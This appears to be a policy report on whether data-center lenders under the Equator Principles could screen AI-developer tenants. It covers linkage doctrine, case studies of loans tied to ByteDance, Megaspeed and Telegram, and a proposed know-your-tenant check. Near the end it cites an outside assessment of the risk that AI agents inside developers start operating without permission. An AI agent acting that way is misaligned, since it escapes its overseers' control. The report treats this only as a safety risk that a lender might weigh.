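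The borrower may not press its tenant very hard. Arup observes that developers who supply only the building and its basic systems may treat damage from operations as a downstream matter and pay it less attention. Their incentives are strongest during construction. When a large technology company orders a building to its own design, it usually makes demands of the landlord, setting standards for energy and water use and reserving the right to audit the developer's work. A landlord in that position may find it awkward to audit its tenant in return, particularly on something as sensitive as model security.

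Timing is also a problem. Arup charts a project from first concept to demolition and shows a bank's influence falling steadily. Early on, the bank can affect the choice of site and the cooling system. Once the building is running, the bank mostly reads reports and suggests small improvements. Early influence is useful for limiting environmental harm, because the design determines so much of it. But the tenant trains and releases its AI models after the building opens, when the bank has the least influence. A bank would have to secure any rights over the tenant's conduct before it lent, without knowing which models the tenant would build.

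### Data use and the purpose of the building

Arup deals directly with what happens on the machines in only two paragraphs of a 41-page document. Section 3.8.5 describes the use of data as an emerging challenge, with risks mainly to privacy and freedom of expression, especially where the law lets a government intercept traffic, restrict content or shut down networks. Arup notes that data-center operators typically do not control how people use the services they host, and says banks should consider local regulation, the borrower's clients and the intended uses. Each bank decides case by case under its own list of excluded or sensitive industries.

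The section does not cover dangerous abilities in AI models, theft of their weights, or decisions to release them. Arup supplies sample questions on governance, energy, emissions, water and waste, but none on data use. A bank employee applying the section to an AI developer would have to write the questions.

An exclusion list is also a poor tool for judging conduct. It usually names activities that a bank refuses to finance, such as the manufacture of certain weapons. A lender worried about AI safety needs to tell a careful developer from a reckless one in the same industry. The rest of the Principles would suit that task better. Members are supposed to assume that any client can comply given enough willingness and time, so they usually respond to a bad finding with an action plan rather than a refusal. Arup's guidance leaves the question of purpose to the exclusion lists, so a bank can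 follow it without asking a tenant to improve.

The UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), which works with banks on sustainability, has defined the subject more broadly. Its *Data Centres and AI Services Sector Brief*, a short guide for banks published in October 2026, treats data centers and AI services as a single sector, so it covers the companies that sell AI as well as the owners of the buildings. The brief is meant to support conversations with clients and high-level screening of transactions, which happen well before anyone negotiates the terms of a loan.

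Banks are still working out what to ask at that stage. On 6 October 2026, bankers and human rights specialists were due to meet in Geneva for a workshop, building on UNEP FI's work on AI, to establish what banks currently raise with their clients in this field. The workshop announcement, Building Bridges' *Banking perspectives on social and human rights impacts of artificial intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that banks pay less attention to social harm than to environmental harm. Banks were still comparing their practices at that point, so they presumably had no standard questions about AI safety.

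### Whether an AI model can be an associated facility

The Principles cover some things that the loan does not pay for, so a supporter of tenant checks might try to fit AI systems into the existing rules. The most promising category is the associated facility, which the IFC defines as one that the project does not fund, that nobody would have built or expanded without the project, and that the project needs to be viable. A new power line to a remote campus is the standard example.

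| Candidate | Funded outside the project | Exists because of the project | Project needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant in the worked example | Yes | Yes, or largely | Yes, for three years |
| Tenant's chips | Usually | Partly, since the tenant could install them elsewhere | Yes, or similar ones |
| AI model trained there | Yes | Seldom, since the tenant could train elsewhere | No, since the rent is due anyway |

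The gas plant easily meets the test. Chips nearly meet it, but including them would bring only electricity use and electronic waste into the review, and banks already consider both. A model fails the last two parts of the test, and a file of numbers is also not a facility in the usual sense of the word.

The fixed rent makes the argument especially hard to win, because the project is viable without any particular model. A developer might build a campus for one training run too large for any other site to power. In that unusual case, the model would exist because of the project, but the project would still collect its rent if the run never happened.

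The IFC's standard on risk management offers one other possible basis for considering a tenant's conduct. It requires borrowers to consider unplanned but predictable developments that their projects cause, even if these occur later or somewhere else. The usual example is a new road that brings settlers and loggers into a forest. A supporter could argue that misuse of AI is a predictable result of building a data center where it is developed. But the standard was written for physical projects and their surroundings, and few banks would read it so broadly without being told to.

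### The comparison with tenants' emissions

Carbon accounting is a closer precedent, because banks have had to decide whether a rented data center's emissions count as the owner's or the tenant's. Companies sort their emissions into three groups. Scope 1 is what they emit directly, Scope 2 comes from the energy they buy, and Scope 3 is all other emissions connected with their business. The Equator Principles require the borrower to count Scopes 1 and 2.

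In a rented data center, emissions from the machines' electricity may count as the tenant's Scope 2 and therefore the landlord's Scope 3. Arup confirms that the landlord, as borrower, does not have to count them. Purchased electricity can account for up to 80% of a data center's lifetime emissions, before any allowance for renewable power or offsets, so a landlord could comply with the Principles while leaving most of its building's emissions out of the inventory.

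Projects that emit at least 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year need a climate risk assessment, whatever their category. On a grid that emits 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour (an illustrative figure), a data center with a steady load of about 29 megawatts reaches that level. The machines in the 1-gigawatt campus, running constantly on the same grid, would emit about 3.5 million tons a year. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the threshold includes emissions from power stations elsewhere that supply energy "used by the project". A smaller rented building may therefore need an assessment only if that phrase covers the tenant's machines.

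Arup nevertheless recommends, as good practice, counting Scope 3 emissions, because doing so helps the bank see risks that the borrower's own figures leave out. This supports the case for tenant checks, since it means a bank can have a legitimate interest in something the tenant controls and can ask about it without holding the borrower fully responsible.

Emissions are much easier to divide than AI harms. A meter records the electricity each building uses. If a bank has lent $1 billion toward a campus that cost $10 billion, the usual accounting method assigns it a tenth of the campus's emissions. Nobody can do the same calculation for a model that a developer trained and ran in many buildings. Even for carbon, Pinsent Masons' *Why carbon attribution is the next data centre sustainability challenge* treats the allocation of AI emissions, and the duty to report them, as open questions. The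 comparison with emissions therefore supports asking a tenant for information, but it gives a bank no way to calculate its share of responsibility for AI harms.

### Harm "directly linked" to a loan

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give supporters a better argument because they do not depend on control. They distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship without having contributed. A company that is only linked to the harm does not have to compensate the victims, but it should use whatever leverage it has over the company responsible to try to prevent or reduce the harm. OECD guidance on project and asset finance, published in 2022, applies the same distinctions to lenders.

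Assessments under the Equator Principles must already cover human rights in line with the due diligence sections of the Guiding Principles. Before adopting the current version, the members consulted Shift, a nonprofit that specializes in the Guiding Principles, on closer alignment, according to the Equator Principles Association's *EPA response to feedback received during review of EPs* (2019). *Human Rights Due Diligence in the Financial Sector*, by BSR, a business network that advises companies on sustainability, includes project finance banks among the institutions that should use their leverage both before and after they lend.

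BSR has also applied the idea of linkage to data centers. In *Data Centers*, Tekişalp, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) warn that a data center may be linked to human rights harms from its customers' AI systems, such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance. They place responsibility for these harms with data-center providers, cloud and software companies, and the customers themselves. Their account of the industry mentions banks only as an example of customers. Applying linkage to a lender would mean extending it from the building's owner to the company that financed the building.

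That step is more convincing for some harms than for others. Suppose a government agency rents a whole data center to track dissidents. The loan paid for the building that runs the tracking system, and most people would probably call that a direct link. If a developer instead trains a model in the building, and a criminal uses it two years later to write malicious software, the link is weaker, because many other loans also helped to produce the model and the criminal made a separate choice. The link is weaker still if careless security at the developer's office in another state lets someone steal a model that never ran in the building.

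A tenant check has to cover the whole company to be useful, but a project loan's link to harm is strongest when the harm passes through the building the loan paid for. A lender could fairly ask about company-wide practice to judge the risk in the building it financed. It would have a harder time arguing that the Guiding Principles make it answerable for everything the company does.

The Guiding Principles cover potential as well as actual harm, and under them a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. A small chance that someone steals a very dangerous model could therefore deserve attention before a more likely but minor breach of privacy. The harm would still have to affect human rights, as an attack on hospitals or a power grid clearly could.

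A bank may also worry that knowing about a harm will make it more responsible for it. In 2017 the UN's human rights office advised that a bank can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it knows about the harm and over time fails to take reasonable steps. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to ask. The Guiding Principles are meant to prevent this by making it part of a company's responsibility to look for harm, but they are not binding law.

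### The argument that lenders are too remote

Opponents of screening tenants can point to ordinary property lending. A bank that finances an office tower does not review the products its tenants sell, and few people think it should. The Equator Principles deal with a project in a particular place, and their procedures are designed for cases where most of the people at risk live nearby. A borrower can consult those people and set up a complaints procedure for them, but it cannot do so for everyone a future AI model might harm.

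It is also hard to say where responsibility would end. If a loan for one building made the bank answerable for the tenant's conduct everywhere, the lenders to the tenant's other buildings would be answerable too, and similar reasoning would extend to the companies that supplied the power and the chips. Twenty banks might each send the same developer their own questionnaire, and few of their environmental specialists would know how to judge the answers. Under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, a company's duty to act on harm it is linked to does not shift responsibility from the company that causes the harm.

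Even proposals to hold banks legally responsible may focus on harm around the data center. Thyagarajan's *Can banks financing AI data centres be held liable* describes a report by the legal research institute BIICL on lending to data centers in India. The report suggests that banks could face claims over their own failure to assess risks, but those claims would rest on local environmental harm, such as pressure on water supplies.

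These are strong reasons not to make a lender pay for a tenant's misconduct, but weaker reasons for the lender not to examine the tenant's conduct. The office tower is a poor comparison for a campus built around one AI company, whose fees ultimately repay the loan. Distance from the tenant isn't enough to excuse a bank either, because banks affect the world mostly through other companies. UNEP FI's *New resources on bank contribution launched* (2026) makes that point about banks' effects on sustainability in general.

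Banks also look far beyond the site when they consider where the equipment came from. Arup suggests asking whether anyone has assessed labor and human rights risks in the supply chain for servers, including the rare earth minerals they may contain. A mine can easily be more contracts away from the lender than the company that trains AI on the finished server, so distance does not seem to justify asking about the minerals but not about how the machines are used. Banks may treat the two differently because they have established standards for mining and labor, while their standards for AI development are much less settled. This supports developing better standards, and perhaps having one qualified reviewer report to all the lenders so that each bank does not have to judge the developer alone.

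### Who is bound by the Principles

The Principles bind only the institutions that adopt them. A full member must have a sample of its deals independently reviewed at least once every three years and include a summary of the review in its annual reporting. Members decide separately how to apply the Principles, and they may not propose a collective boycott of any client, sector or project. They could not use the framework to agree to turn down a reckless AI developer, though each bank could do so on its own.

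Members could extend the Principles to tenant conduct by voting for a new version. They have widened the scope before, adding estimates of greenhouse gas emissions in 2013 and assessments of climate risk and human rights in 2020. The 2026 guidance cannot add tenant conduct because it only explains the existing rules.

A new version would not bind some of the most important lenders. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America all left the group in 2024. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reports that they did so after changes to its governance and its rules for signatories. Republican politicians were also pressing US banks over environmental and social policies at the time, but Devex does not establish that this pressure led the banks to leave. Crosman names all four among the biggest backers of data centers, along with Goldman Sachs and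 Morgan Stanley.

A loan from one of the four can still come under the Principles if a member bank lends alongside it. Lenders to the same project usually sign one loan agreement, so a single member can insist on environmental and social covenants that the borrower owes to all of them. This works only while the borrower needs the member's money. A developer that can borrow the full amount from non-member banks and private credit funds can avoid the Principles.

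Refinancing leaves further gaps in coverage. The Principles cover five financial products, and bonds are not among them. A bridge loan is covered if the borrower intends to replace it with project finance or a qualifying corporate loan, so on a literal reading a bridge to a bond sale could fall outside. The banks at Hubbard expected repayment from bonds or other loans, so it is unclear whether the Principles would apply there even to a member bank. Refinancing of an existing project loan is covered only if the original lenders applied the Principles, the project has not changed materially, and construction is unfinished. A bank that refinances a completed building therefore has no duty under the Principles to review it, even though the tenant may have ten years of AI development ahead.

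Banks outside the Principles can still set their own conditions. Citi and JPMorgan had left the Principles when they added terms on US chip-export rules to the loan for Bain's data-center company. Because those terms covered an existing legal restriction, the banks had a clear rule to copy into the contract and a clear reason to care whether the borrower obeyed it.

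## Cases in which lenders acted on who the tenant was

Citi and JPMorgan asked Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based operator owned by the private equity firm Bain Capital, to accept chip-export terms. Its loans are the best-documented case of lenders reacting to a tenant. In most of the other known cases, the tenant was Chinese or the lenders feared trouble over chips that Chinese companies would use. Bankers described nearly all of these events anonymously and the borrowers mostly declined to comment, so the lenders' reasons are harder to establish than their actions.

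### Bridge Data Centres and Megaspeed

Bridge Data Centres (2025) announced a $2.8 billion bank loan in March 2025. Citi and JPMorgan committed about $120 million each, together 8.6% of the total, according to The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips*. The money went toward a facility in Malaysia whose customers included ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Megaspeed International, a Singaporean "neocloud". A neocloud is a young cloud company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power.

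US authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia has said its own inquiry found no evidence of diversion. According to a joint statement by the US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), the investigation began in 2024, before the banks made the loan. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

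According to Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*, the two US banks missed the risk. They could hardly have known about an unannounced investigation, and Nvidia did not blacklist Megaspeed until three months after the loan. To spot the problem earlier, they would have had to look into the ownership and customers of a company that was not their borrower.

In February 2026, Bridge sent its lenders a memo about the change of tenant. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* reports that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed. Bridge gave no reason for the change. It was approaching banks for more money at about the same time, and by March it wanted to double the existing loan to at least $5 billion and raise another $6 billion for Thailand.

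No report establishes that the lenders forced Megaspeed out. Bridge had its own reasons to avoid attention from US investigators, and a customer that could no longer buy from Nvidia might not have been able to keep paying rent. Landlords sometimes drop a tenant without any lender involved. In March 2025 the Malaysian developer Exsim ended a contract with Aperia Cloud Services after Singapore charged two Aperia executives with fraud, for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers containing Nvidia chips. KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated* reports that Exsim had funded that data center itself. Still, Bridge needed billions of dollars from banks and evidently thought they would want to know that Megaspeed had gone.

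The swap also shows the limits of checking only the company that signs the contract. Zenlayer is a cloud provider too, so a lender would have had to ask about Zenlayer's customers to learn who would use the computers.

Citi and JPMorgan went further on the next loan, which could grow to $6.6 billion. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that they had added terms making Bridge responsible for following US export controls, including the Entity List of foreign companies that US firms need a license to supply. A breach could let the banks declare a default. These terms were more specific than the sanctions clauses such loans usually contain. Dina, summarizing the report, notes that the documents could still change. The banks' head offices in New York made the decision before the burst of publicity about Megaspeed that month.

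About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their loan terms. The bankers thought US banks had more to lose if something went wrong. But if such lenders join the Bridge loan on the same documents, they could benefit from a clause they had not requested.

A week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). The department cited a significant risk of chip diversion but did not find that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). If Megaspeed had still been a customer, the listing would have immediately raised a question under the new terms.

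The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that by early December the loan's syndication, the sale of shares in it to other banks, was running late while Citi, JPMorgan and others sought stricter protections. It is therefore still unknown whether a signed agreement will keep the default clause.

### Loans for chips that Chinese companies would use

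Late in 2025 a Western bank declined to finance a Malaysian data-center operator because of a link to China. People involved told Bloomberg that the bank thought the risk of "potential US pushback" was too high. At least nine bankers at global lenders had similar worries about such deals.

At the time, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in data centers outside China. The Western bank refused a deal over a tenant link that broke no known law because it expected the US government to object. Bankers had seen Republican senators accuse the venture capital firm Benchmark of aiding Beijing, and the US Treasury send it a letter of inquiry, after it backed Manus AI, a Chinese startup.

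JPMorgan seems to have had similar doubts about PaleBlueDot AI, a Silicon Valley company that wanted about $300 million for Nvidia chips in Tokyo. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, would have used the chips. JPMorgan helped prepare marketing materials for other lenders, but after at least four months the deal had made little progress, partly because of these concerns. PaleBlueDot later sought about $600 million from private credit investors for a site in South Korea that would also serve Xiaohongshu. Lenders have since asked whether that site needs a US license, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

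On 16 November 2026, Washington announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand would need licenses to buy advanced US chips, as would some data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Within two days, bankers had stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean neocloud, for chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) reports that bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or staying out for fear of violating the rules.

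| Borrower | Loan | Expected user | What lenders did by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance and others | Delayed syndication |
| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | ByteDance | Froze work on the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba and others | One bank declined; others took a closer look |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |
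| Zankore | up to $3.1 billion | Not reported | Stalled syndication and questioned the borrower |

Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, found no reported cancellations by the end of November among the first four loans, which total about $7.8 billion. Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, signed its loan in September but had not drawn on it by early December. Reuters reports that its lenders, including Citi, the European banks ING and Natixis, and the Asian bank UOB, were by then asking whether its chips could legally enter Indonesia and serve remote users. It does not report that they had rewritten their contracts.

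Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders were tightening requirements and might ask a borrower to show its US license before it could draw money for chips. This would be a drawstop, which lets a lender refuse further instalments of a loan until the borrower meets a condition. Purush added that data-center operators might ask customers to name the users of the computing power and to report any change. A lender examining AI safety practice would need to ask much the same questions, at least to find out whose practice to examine.

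The lenders had two fears. The first was ordinary credit risk, since a borrower without a license might have no chips to rent out and no way to repay. Nvidia has offered guarantees and other support to some cloud companies, which could reduce that risk. The second was that the bank itself would break the law or anger the US government. A guarantee doesn't protect against that, so even a lender well protected against default has a reason to look at the tenant. A tenant's poor safety practices don't create a comparable risk for the lender unless a law holds the lender responsible for them.

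Lenders had known for years that Chinese companies might lose access to these data centers, but they lent anyway. Data-center companies in the Asia-Pacific region had borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). Then, within a day of a single announcement, several bankers turned down or postponed deals. Lenders still did not give up on the region, where borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centers between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025.

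### ByteDance in Norway and Finland

European data centers with ByteDance or TikTok as a tenant have also lost potential lenders, for somewhat different reasons. The Financial Times' *Data centre deals attract billions despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that some investors balked at Green Mountain's data center in Norway and a project in Finland by DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, because they were concerned about data privacy and unpredictable relations with China. The privacy concern is closer to tenant conduct than anything in the Bridge case, because it was about what ByteDance might do with users' data. TikTok has been trying to address it by storing European data locally.

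The refusals did not stop the project. In 2025 Green Mountain secured €371 million from a group led by Macquarie Capital Principal Finance, with the Japanese bank Nomura, the German investor Patrizia and the Austrian infrastructure lender Kommunalkredit. Nobody has reported that ByteDance had to change anything to satisfy these lenders. The refusals could still have raised Green Mountain's borrowing costs, but the loan's price is not public.

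Some people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that ByteDance itself had insisted on having no US banks or investors in the 2024 fundraising. ByteDance responded that it works with global financial institutions, including US ones, in the ordinary course of business. If the sources are right, the list of lenders partly reflects ByteDance's wishes, and a lender's absence does not necessarily mean that it refused to take part.

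The account of DayOne's case is less complete. DayOne planned to invest €1.2 billion in a data center in Lahti and to work with a Finnish partner at a second site, but the Financial Times does not identify the project that investors avoided or describe how DayOne paid for it. 董 reports that DayOne paused its plan to list shares in the United States after the November chip rules. The pause may have had more to do with its business in Southeast Asia than with Finland.

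Owners have a reason to accept a tenant that puts off some lenders, because higher rent can pay for a more expensive loan. One investor told the Financial Times that data-center owners often have to choose between a more lucrative offer from a Chinese tenant and one from an American cloud company that looks safer. Investors also distinguish between Chinese companies. Several lenders described Alibaba as a stable and popular tenant, but a bank still declined the Digital Halo loan despite that reputation once the new chip rules applied.

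Banks will also lend to ByteDance itself. Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Citi and JPMorgan were coordinating a $29.6 billion loan to the company, after nearly 30 banks offered more than it had first requested. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026) reports that ByteDance also paid less than before. People familiar with the loan told Reuters that most of the money would support AI plans and projects outside China.

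The loan came two months before the new rules, so the banks might be more careful today. But Citi and JPMorgan are unlikely to have objected to ByteDance as a company while they were raising that much money for it. At Bridge, they were concerned about whether particular chips in a particular place were legal. A general loan to ByteDance does not tie a bank to those chips in the same way.

### Telegram near Amsterdam

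Switch Datacenters, a Dutch operator, spent more than a year trying to refinance a data center outside Amsterdam. Some investors resisted because the messaging app Telegram is a tenant there. According to the Financial Times, they worried about Telegram's content moderation, its users and its owner's alleged links to Russia. In 2024, France had opened an investigation into whether Telegram had failed to moderate criminal activity, including drug trafficking and terrorism.

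Telegram calls the alleged Russian links "absurd" and points out that Russia has blocked the app and fined the company. It also says its staff and automated tools remove millions of pieces of harmful public content every day.

This is the closest known case to screening on AI conduct. The lenders thought content moderation was relevant to a property loan, even though it is a company's choice about how to run its product and most of the harm from doing it badly falls on people far from the data center. The comparison is weaker because the lenders also had a geopolitical worry, and no report separates the effects of the two concerns. The French investigation may weaken it further by having made moderation look like a legal risk to the tenant, which a lender would care about regardless of the harm to others.

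ESR Group, an asset manager, was in talks to provide Switch with debt or equity. It had similar concerns but took some comfort that Telegram's lease could end within a few years and another tenant could move in, according to one of the people. Lenders normally want a lease that nobody can leave, but the chance that this one would end made the deal more attractive. The expected remedy was to wait for Telegram to leave, and none of the investors is known to have offered Switch money on condition that Telegram improve its moderation.

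### Comparing the cases

| Case | What worried lenders | What they did | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 2025 loan | No reported concern about Megaspeed at signing | Lent $2.8 billion | Bridge replaced Megaspeed within a year |
| Bridge, larger loan | Breach of US chip rules | Citi and JPMorgan sought export-control terms | Loan delayed, wording unsettled |
| Malaysian operator, 2025 | US reaction to a China link | One Western bank declined | Not reported |
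| PaleBlueDot, Tokyo | US reaction to a Chinese user | Held back | Unclear |
| Southeast Asian loans, late 2026 | Missing licenses | Declined, paused or asked questions | Delays |
| Green Mountain | Data privacy, relations with China | Some refused | Other lenders provided €371 million |
| DayOne, Finland | Data privacy, relations with China | Some refused | Financing not reported |
| Switch | Alleged Russian links, moderation, users | Resisted for over a year | Talks with ESR |

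These cases show that lenders can look past their borrower to the tenant, and even to the tenant's customers, within days when they want to. Lenders asked who was using the building in the Indonesian case, so a bank that claims it has no way to find this out would have to explain why its situation is different.

These cases are much weaker evidence that lenders would act on AI safety. Legal or political exposure was the main concern in almost every case, and the lenders were mostly protecting themselves. Export controls also give lenders a clear rule to check, whereas no government issues a license certifying that an AI developer tests its models carefully enough. In Telegram's case, which required the most judgment about a tenant's behavior, investors only hesitated.

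The reason for the objection also seems to affect whether another lender steps in. Green Mountain's lenders disagreed about a political risk, so those comfortable with ByteDance could take the business. The November chip rules applied to every lender's borrowers at once, and a private credit fund backed away from GMI Cloud just as some banks backed away from other deals. If AI safety remained a matter of each lender's preference, a screened-out project would probably fare more like Green Mountain. The sample is small, though, and the Southeast Asian loans were only a few weeks into their delays, so replacement lenders may yet appear.

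The public cases are also a biased sample. Reporters hear about large loans that run into trouble, often from frustrated or nervous bankers. Reporters would not hear about a bank that quietly rejected a tenant at the first meeting, or one that investigated a tenant and was satisfied. Lenders may therefore screen tenants more often than this list suggests, perhaps for reasons that never come up in a dispute over chips.

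### Loans conditioned on AI safety

None of these loans is known to include a condition on AI safety practice, such as a requirement to accept an outside safety audit. The Bridge terms are the most similar in form, because a breach could lead to a default, but they concern the chips and the companies that receive them. Bridge could comply fully even if a customer trained a dangerous model on legally purchased hardware.

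The lack of reported cases is only moderate evidence that no lender has attached an AI safety condition to a data-center loan. Loan agreements are usually confidential, and the reporters who covered these deals were asking about China and Russia, so a safety condition in another loan could have gone unreported. Still, banks like to publicize loans with environmental conditions, and the first bank to add an AI safety condition would have good reason to do the same.

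## How a know-your-tenant check would work

A know-your-tenant check is a review, before lending and at intervals afterwards, of who uses a data center, what they use it for, and their record of conduct. Within days of the US changing its chip rules in November 2026, lenders in Southeast Asia began asking who would use the machines they were financing. The check would make such questions routine and extend them to AI safety. No lender has announced a check that covers safety practice, so the procedure below is a proposal. It combines customer checks that banks already run with documents that AI developers already publish, and it does not require the lender to test a model.

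### Customer checks at banks and cloud companies

US law has long required banks to know their customers. A bank must identify each customer and its owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for compute providers, mostly cloud companies that rent out AI chips. These companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips, so a Chinese company could remotely use chips that it could not legally import.

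Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to check any customer whose project would exceed a set amount of computation, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out the total without looking at a customer's data. They would record the customer's owners and purpose, look into anyone the customer sublet to, and report high-risk customers to the government. If developers' voluntary safety commitments ever became law, providers would also confirm that a customer was following them before giving it access, which would be very close to checking a tenant's conduct.

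In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. It had not made the rule final a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training. The November 2026 chip rules revive the part of the proposal that concerns China, but they do not cover how an American developer tests or secures its models.

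A cloud company can see roughly how heavily a customer uses its chips, and it can cut off access the same day. A lender can't see the chips or the customer, and at most it can stop paying out loan instalments. The lender's advantage is that it can question the tenant before the building exists, while the tenant still needs the loan to close.

### Identifying the users

The lender starts by listing everyone who will use the building. The lease names the anchor tenant, but the tenant may have a parent company, subtenants and cloud customers that the loan documents don't mention. For each company, the lender can ask for the information that Egan and Heim proposed providers should collect: proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The lender may not be able to confirm the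 answers in a government register, because the US Treasury exempted American companies from its ownership register in March 2025.

A cloud company with thousands of customers can't name them all to a lender, so the lender could ask only about users above a cut-off, say 10% of the building's computing capacity. Suppose a cloud company rents a 200-megawatt building, gives 150 megawatts to one AI developer and splits the rest among hundreds of small customers. The lender would review only the cloud company and that developer. Under the same cut-off, Zenlayer would have had to name its largest customers when it replaced Megaspeed at Bridge's site in Malaysia.

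### Screening for legal bars

Next, the lender checks these names against official lists, such as the Treasury's sanctions list and the Entity List. It also checks whether the chips need an export license and whether any court or regulator has restricted the tenant's activities. This step takes little judgment, because a match stops the loan until lawyers resolve it.

A clean result is weak evidence of good conduct. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List 20 months after the banks had lent to Bridge, so a search at signing would have found nothing. The lender should therefore consider known investigations and pending lawsuits when it assesses the tenant's conduct, even though they don't legally prevent the loan.

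### Sorting sites by risk

A building that hosts company payrolls needs much less scrutiny than one where a developer trains frontier models, the most capable of the day. The Equator categories would not separate the two, so the lender needs its own tiers.

| Tier | Use of the building | Depth of the check | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A developer trains frontier models or tests unreleased ones | All questions, with an outside reviewer | Every six months |
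| Middle | A developer runs released models for customers or trains less capable ones | All questions, from public documents | Every year |
| Low | Ordinary cloud hosting with no large AI user | Identity and legal bars only | Every three years |

The intervals are suggestions. Anthropic's latest risk report covered six months, so a lender that checks every six months would usually have something new to read.

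Sorting buildings by computing capacity would work badly, though it would be simpler because the landlord knows roughly how many chips it has to power. Almost any large building with one AI tenant could perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's AI safety law starts to apply, within a year, whether or not the tenant ever trains a frontier model there. Suppose a building holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A tenth as many chips would take 289 days.

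A capable model may also stay below the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computing. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. The lender would do better to ask the tenant what it will do in the building, then judge whether the answer is plausible from the number of chips and how they are networked.

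### Evidence a lender could obtain

For a site in the high or middle tier, the lender then gathers evidence on seven questions. It could answer most of them at least partly from documents.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Has the developer set written limits on dangerous abilities? | Safety framework, with a record of changes |
| Does it test models during training and before release? | System cards, risk reports, outside evaluations |
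| Do its safeguards work, including those that contain models and protect weights? | Security auditors' reports, incident reports |
| How did it respond to its last serious incident? | Technical reports, press coverage, copies of filings to regulators |
| Who can stop a training run or a release? | Safety framework, signed statement from a board committee |
| Do outsiders check its work, and on what terms? | Published reviews, with their notes on access and redaction |
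| Does it obey the law? | Court records, regulators' decisions |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the results. Like most evidence on this list, it comes from the company under review, so the lender should give more weight to statements that would harm the developer if they proved false.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) penalizes AI developers for materially false statements. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. A developer of that size must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to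 the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a materially false statement is up to $1 million, which is small for a company of this size, but the legal duty still makes an SB 53 framework better evidence than a blog post. The state keeps the incident reports confidential, so a lender would have to get copies from the tenant.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send detailed safety reports on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, while the public sees at most a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code. The framework also mentions SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor tests a company's security controls over several months. Banks routinely request reports from these audits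 from their own suppliers and know how to read them.

Outside evaluations are the best evidence of how a developer behaves, especially when one evaluator assesses several companies on the same terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. A lender could use the results to compare tenants, but the assessment window closed in mid-March, so the report doesn't cover the many developments at OpenAI that summer.

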